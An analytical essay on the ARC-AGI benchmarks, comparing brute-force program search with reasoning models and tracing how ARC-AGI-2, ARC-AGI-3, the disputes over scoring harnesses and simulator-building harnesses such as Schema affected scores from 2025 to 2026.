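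In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that how well current models reason depends on how much they know about the subject. They consider that a type of task can be reliably automated if the training data covers the subject well enough and the answers can be checked. They say human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way.

Their evidence is that reasoning models have done well in mathematics, programming and ARC, where both conditions hold. But success in these areas, where knowledge is plentiful, doesn't show that models fail when they have little of it. The contrast with people is also one of degree, since ARC is designed on the assumption that people bring core knowledge with them. But a child has this knowledge by about the age of four, without having seen an ARC puzzle.

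### The same tests for a brute-force solver

A brute-force solver does very well on some of these tests. Its rule is a program that people can read, and that program certainly produced the answer. Given ten test grids, it applies the same rule to all ten. Replacing digits with symbols doesn't affect the result once the software can load the file, and enlarging the grid matters only if the program depends on fixed sizes or distances.

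With the right program, a brute-force search would also pass most of the tests in *PotARCin*. It already has the definition, and it can judge a pair by running the program on the input and comparing the outputs. It can repair a pair by replacing the output, and invent one by running the program on a new grid. Only working backwards would require another search. These tests therefore measure consistent use of a rule, which doesn't require much of what people would call understanding.

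But the program may fit the examples only by accident, and then the solver will apply the wrong rule every time. Claude's rule about the second-smallest colour number could easily be a short program in a DSL that can count and sort colours. A person reading the program could see that it has nothing to do with the middle of the line, but the solver would accept it because it fits the examples.

Nobody seems to have sorted a brute-force solver's programs into intended and accidental ones, as Beger and colleagues did for o3's rules. A rougher comparison is how often a rule that fits all the examples also gives the right test grid. For o3 on the text version of ConceptARC, with medium effort and Python, the rate was 83%. For the program-search solvers discussed earlier, it ranged from at most 75% for Icecuber to 90% for ARGA. The puzzles differ, so these figures can't rank the solvers, but o3's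 fitting rules were not obviously more trustworthy than the search programs.

A solver that relies on search can therefore still abstract, because search is how it finds a rule and abstraction depends on which rule it finds. An enumerator can find exactly the rule the designer intended, especially if that rule is short in its language, while a reasoning model can go straight to a rule about colour numbers that works only by coincidence.

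The intended rule can be uncertain. In one ARC task, each row of a 3 by 3 grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. Michael Hodel's program for generating more examples extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Beger and colleagues considered that too broad for a solver to infer from the examples. When they tested the models' programs for all the training tasks on Hodel's more varied grids, only about 3% passed. Many of the programs that failed may have captured the rule the examples showed, but not Hodel's more general one.

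## Puzzles designed to defeat trial and error

In January 2025, a few weeks after ARC Prize announced o3's scores, Pfister and Jud (2025) argued in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that ARC was the wrong kind of test for general intelligence. Both were researchers at Lab42, a Swiss institute that ran the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They wrote that a solver can succeed on ARC by "massive trialling of combinations of predefined operations", and that o3 got its 87.5% this way.

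The case for brute-force search on ARC rests on two features of the puzzles. Every rule combines core-knowledge operations that a programmer can write down in advance, as Hodel did in arc-dsl. Each input also has only one correct output, so a solver can check any number of candidate rules against the examples before submitting an answer.

Pfister and Jud argue that most problems outside ARC come with neither a ready-made representation nor a harmless way to test solutions. Someone planning a journey has to decide what matters, such as time and money, before comparing routes. Pfister and Jud think finding such a representation is often the harder part of a problem. Testing solutions can also do harm, since pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink and a mistake at the wheel can cause a serious accident. They conclude that o3's score reflects knowledge and computing power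 rather than intelligence, which they define as achieving diverse goals in diverse worlds efficiently and with little knowledge.

### Whether o3 had its operations in advance

The finite set of operations in any programming language can express every rule a computer can follow, including every ARC rule. But brute force needs a set in which the solutions are short, and nobody has written one that covers the hidden tasks. Pfister and Jud note that Chollet's list of core knowledge looks incomplete. Some tasks use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which the list omits. It is also unclear where the list should stop, since addition leads to multiplication, then to division and prime numbers.

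o3 had no list of operations at all. It read the example grids as text and wrote an output grid, so any operations it used came from its training, which included 300 of the public ARC tasks. If "predefined" only means "learned beforehand", it also describes the concepts that people bring to the puzzles.

The evidence that o3 relies on massive trial and error is also weak. Pfister and Jud quote Chollet's remark that o3 has to explore an enormous number of paths, but Chollet was speculating. At low compute, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per task, enough, by the earlier estimate, to write out roughly 1,000 candidate rules. Icecuber goes through up to ten million pieces and scored 17% on the same set.

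### How much the free check is worth

Pfister and Jud treat a rule as correct if it reproduces every example, but such a rule can still give the wrong test grid, as the earlier results for Icecuber and o3 showed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes a solver that Johan Land built to address this problem. It generates up to 29 candidate answers per task by reasoning in text, from images and in code, and three model judges then compare the full reasoning behind them. Land found that the right answer was often in the minority, and the judges' choices solved seven more test grids than a majority vote would have.

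Land's solver failed one task in which a person might see spaceships with coloured particles near their exhausts. The rule moves the particles to the nose of each ship and lines them up in the ship's direction of travel. All of the solver's 29 candidates were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

Automatic checking matters more during training. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could use it to train a model on millions of ARC-like tasks. The model would invent tasks and try to solve them, a program would check the solutions, and the developer would train the model on the reasoning that worked. The model would then need much less adaptation on hidden tasks. ARC Prize believes frontier models have had this kind of dense exposure to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it.

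This is a better argument for Pfister and Jud's conclusion than the number of samples o3 used. They also complain that ARC limits computing during the test but ignores the computing used in training. If a developer has already done the trial and error during training, the model can answer a hidden puzzle in a few attempts and its score will look efficient.

It is harder to say how many real problems lack an easy check. Pfister and Jud accept that unrestricted trial works in mathematics, and that exception is now large. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers now say frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Their examples are OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The coffee machine and the car are different, because a robot cannot use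 a proof checker to find out in advance whether its action will work.

### Several rules in one puzzle

Pfister and Jud thought that ARC's weaknesses were inherent in its format and that minor adjustments could not remove them. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released two months later, kept the format and changed the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2*, the technical report on the new set, lists making the tasks "less brute-forcible" among its goals. According to Land, ARC Prize removed or redesigned evaluation tasks that were too easy for brute-force search. The new tasks also tend to have larger grids and more objects, and many combine rules in ways that were rare in ARC-AGI-1:

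- Several rules apply at once. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.
- Each step depends on the previous one. The solver may have to place objects one by one, where the position of each depends on where the last one went.
- The context changes the rule. Shapes might go in a stack on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outlines.
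- The puzzle defines its own symbols. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key: a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

Combining rules makes a blind search take much longer. At Icecuber's 142 choices per step and a million chains per second, a three-step rule takes up to three seconds to find. A task that combines two such rules takes up to 95 days, unless the solver can detect when it has found the first rule. If a rule depends on context, a language without conditions may have no program for it at all.

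Icecuber scored 1.6% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, or about two tasks out of 120. However, the other methods did almost as badly:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 score as a share of ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020 contest winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% | 9% |
| o3, medium | 53.0% | 3.0% | 6% |
| The ARChitects (2024 contest) | 56.0% | 2.5% | 4% |
| o1-pro, low | 23.3% | 0.9% | 4% |

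Icecuber kept a larger share of its ARC-AGI-1 score on ARC-AGI-2 than the neural systems did, though ARC Prize warns that scores under 5% are mostly noise. These results show that ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for every kind of solver in early 2025, but not that it was especially resistant to brute force.

### How people did on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people in supervised sessions. Each person received $115–150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every correct task, far more than the $10 LeGris and colleagues paid their online workers. People took 2.7 minutes per task on average. Their performance had no clear relationship with their occupation, programming experience or self-rated puzzle skill.

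The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on at least two people having solved each task in the final set. But ARC Prize dropped candidate tasks that fewer than two people had solved, so this figure is partly a result of the selection. It also combines different people's successes, just as the 49% figure for the 2020 contest combines those of different entries. A single solver is better compared with people's average success rate, which was 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when ARC Prize averaged the results by task.

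### AlexNot

AlexNot, a symbolic search solver from 2026, did much better on ARC-AGI-2 than Icecuber had, without any neural network. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public evaluation set, a score of 13.33%. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035.

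AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples, trading off the program's complexity against its errors. This is close to the description-length rule that MADIL uses. Its evolutionary search varies promising programs and keeps the versions that score better. Pattern-matchers, pieces of ordinary code based on core knowledge, guide the choice of variations. For example, one that detected symmetry could suggest adding a mirroring step. AlexNot also tracks several hypotheses at once and ends with a range of possible answers, each with an estimated probability.

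The search is therefore far from exhaustive. Even at a million programs per second, a search could cover only 7% of Icecuber's four-step chains in 30 seconds. AlexNot concentrates on programs similar to those that already explain part of the data, and never tests most of the others. It will probably miss a correct program if no similar program explains part of the data.

The gap between 1.6% and 13.33% only roughly measures what this guidance adds, because the two solvers use different languages and attempted different sets. ARC Prize matched the sets closely for human difficulty, but developers can look at the public tasks. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses a hidden, semi-private set of tasks. NVARC had scored 24.03% in 2025, though on the private set.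 The gain suggests that AlexNot solves some tasks that NVARC misses.

Case and Danger present AlexNot as an argument for combining the two approaches, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot adds very little computation, and it gets through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest hardware.

### From 24% to 91%

NVARC's winning entry in 2025 cost about $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won a year later with 91.25% on the private set. Three other teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target.

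| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium | 3.0% | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | Private |
| Early 2026 | Land's solver | 72.9% | Semi-private |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Semi-private |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | Private |

Land's solver, at $39 per task, was the first system in the table to reach the range of the human averages, and the later ones are well above it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already announced that 2026 would be the set's last year and that the top score would receive the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's prize as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

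The 91.25% score is more trustworthy than the scores from the 2020 contest, which had no second hidden set. In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, the leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private tasks, and a separate private set determines the winner.

News reports of the result don't explain how Chen's system works. However, the contest's limits on time and hardware rule out drawing a thousand long samples per task, as o3-preview did at high compute. Under the same limits, Frieder's coding agents reached 87.22% on the leaderboard by writing and testing programs. So ARC-AGI-2 stopped blind enumeration, but well-guided program search worked on it within two years.

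### When every trial costs a move

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, abandoned the format that Pfister and Jud had criticised. Each of its 135 tasks is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions or example solutions, and has to work out what these actions do and how to win.

A player can no longer test ideas for free, because the score depends on how many actions each level takes. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score for a completed level as

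level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

where *a* is the number of actions the AI system took and *h* is the human baseline. Ten people try each game, and *h* comes from a player near the middle of those who completed the level. If four or five people finished, for example, it is the third-best count. Squaring the ratio makes waste expensive:

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Level score |
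|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

When ARC Prize tests a model, it also stops each level once the model has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. Later levels count for more, because a player might get through an easy opening level by luck. In a five-level game, a system that solved only the first two levels, using three times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 2%.

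ARC Prize also checked that luck was not enough to win. It ran random players for up to a million steps and required them to fail every level after the first. Its designers mapped each level as a graph of positions, merging sequences of moves that led to the same position, much as Icecuber merges equivalent programs. They used the graph to estimate how often a random player would win, and set a limit of one in 10,000 attempts. They relaxed these rules for opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In one public game, a random player wins the opening level once in 355 attempts, which is well above the limit.

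The designers could run this exhaustive search because they had the game's code and could execute it as often as they liked. A contestant can only play the game. However, the scoring counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at any length or run its own programs without lowering its score.

### The dispute over harnesses

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%. By November, several models scored near 100%, but their scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions.

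| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize originally wanted to keep special harnesses out of its official results, reasoning that a general intelligence should not need outside help with each new kind of task. It had hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three public games, then tested them on the other public games too. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that much of the gain came from strategies that people had built into the harnesses.

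In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders make a different complaint, that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn with only brief notes. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens.

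ARC Prize now reports results from both its standard harness and providers' adapters. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes, while an adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. I think the adapter is the better guide to whether a model can learn a game, since a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly. This kind of memory helps in any long task, so ARC Prize's evidence against game-specific strategies doesn't count against it. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies under the same conditions, and outsiders can read its notes.

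OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% rather than 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who failed to finish a level. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error within the games.

With the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost of the whole test from $48,090 to $26,098. Because the model reasoned more about each move, it needed fewer moves and so made fewer calls. In brute-force search, by contrast, a higher score always costs more.

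Doing well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles doesn't guarantee success in ARC-AGI-3's games. In ARC Prize's table of results, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap between the two models on the games.

### Schema and the learned simulator

A player can get around the cost of real moves by building a copy of the game. Schema, a harness that came out in July 2026, has a language model do this in code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare the process to physics. It works like this:

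1. The model decides what the coloured cells represent, such as objects, their properties and the relations between them.
2. It writes a program that predicts how the game will change after each action.
3. Schema tests the program against every move made so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program, or its idea of what the objects are.
4. The model uses the program to plan a series of moves without touching the real game.
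5. It plays the plan, and revises both the plan and the program if the game does something unexpected.

The middle steps are program search again. Each past move is an example pair, with a grid and an action as the input and the next grid as the output. Fifty moves provide fifty pairs, while an ARC-AGI-1 task typically has three. The player can also choose which example to get next. Suppose every press of a key so far has moved a red object down four squares, where it touched a blue one. The rules "move four squares" and "move until it touches something" both fit. In an ARC-AGI-1 task the solver would have to guess between them, but here the player can use a few moves to put the objects six squares apart, then press the key to see which rule is right.

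Once the program is accurate, the model can use it for rapid trial and error without using up actions in the real game. Suppose a level has four possible moves per turn and a solution of twelve moves, which makes about 17 million possible sequences of that length. If people need 20 actions for the level, ARC Prize stops the model at 100, so it could try at most eight full sequences in the real game. If the program tests 100,000 sequences per second, it would get through all 17 million in under three minutes.

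With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. When a game scored below 80%, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which helped both results. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and ARC Prize doesn't accept them as a measure of progress because developers can study them while building a harness.

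Other systems have done well without a full simulator. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, cites research in which an agent keeps a log of the game outside its context and looks up only the relevant parts. That agent scored comparably to Schema and a similar harness with between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens they used. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. Its entry at an earlier stage of the contest also wrote code, but ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and using images rather than to hand-built tools.

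### What is left of the argument

Pfister and Jud wrote that a robot could practise grasping a cup in simulation before trying it with a real one, but only if its designers already knew enough about cups and grasping to build the simulation. They therefore counted simulation as the use of an existing skill, and thought it could not help under unknown conditions.

Schema is a counterexample. The model writes its own simulator after a limited number of moves in an unfamiliar game, without being given a list of the game's operations. To do this, it first has to decide what the objects are. Pfister and Jud said ARC let solvers skip this step of finding a representation. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without Schema when it recorded the rules of hidden games in its own shorthand. So a method can depend on massive trial and still cope with an unknown world, if it can first learn a good enough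 model of that world.

The point about knowledge is harder to dismiss. The games use only core knowledge, such as objects, gravity and symmetry, all of which appear in a language model's training data. ARC Prize tried to make each game new. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. It also deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. But it warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games, and more than five months passed between the launch and Astra's 99.9%.

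The games are also unusually easy to simulate, because nothing changes between the player's moves and only a few actions are available. Pfister and Jud proposed a much broader test in which a system would face about ten unfamiliar worlds, once each. One might be a simulation of Mars where it has to build a shelter, and another a gas planet in a universe with four dimensions. If a system learned to simulate those worlds accurately, that would be much stronger evidence against Pfister and Jud's argument than success at these games.

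Learning a simulator also requires making mistakes, so it only works where mistakes do little harm. A wrong move in ARC-AGI-3 uses up an action and perhaps loses some progress in the level. A robot can learn how a coffee machine works by spoiling a few cups, but it can't learn to drive by having accidents. It would need to learn from recordings of other drivers, or from a simulator that someone else has already tested.
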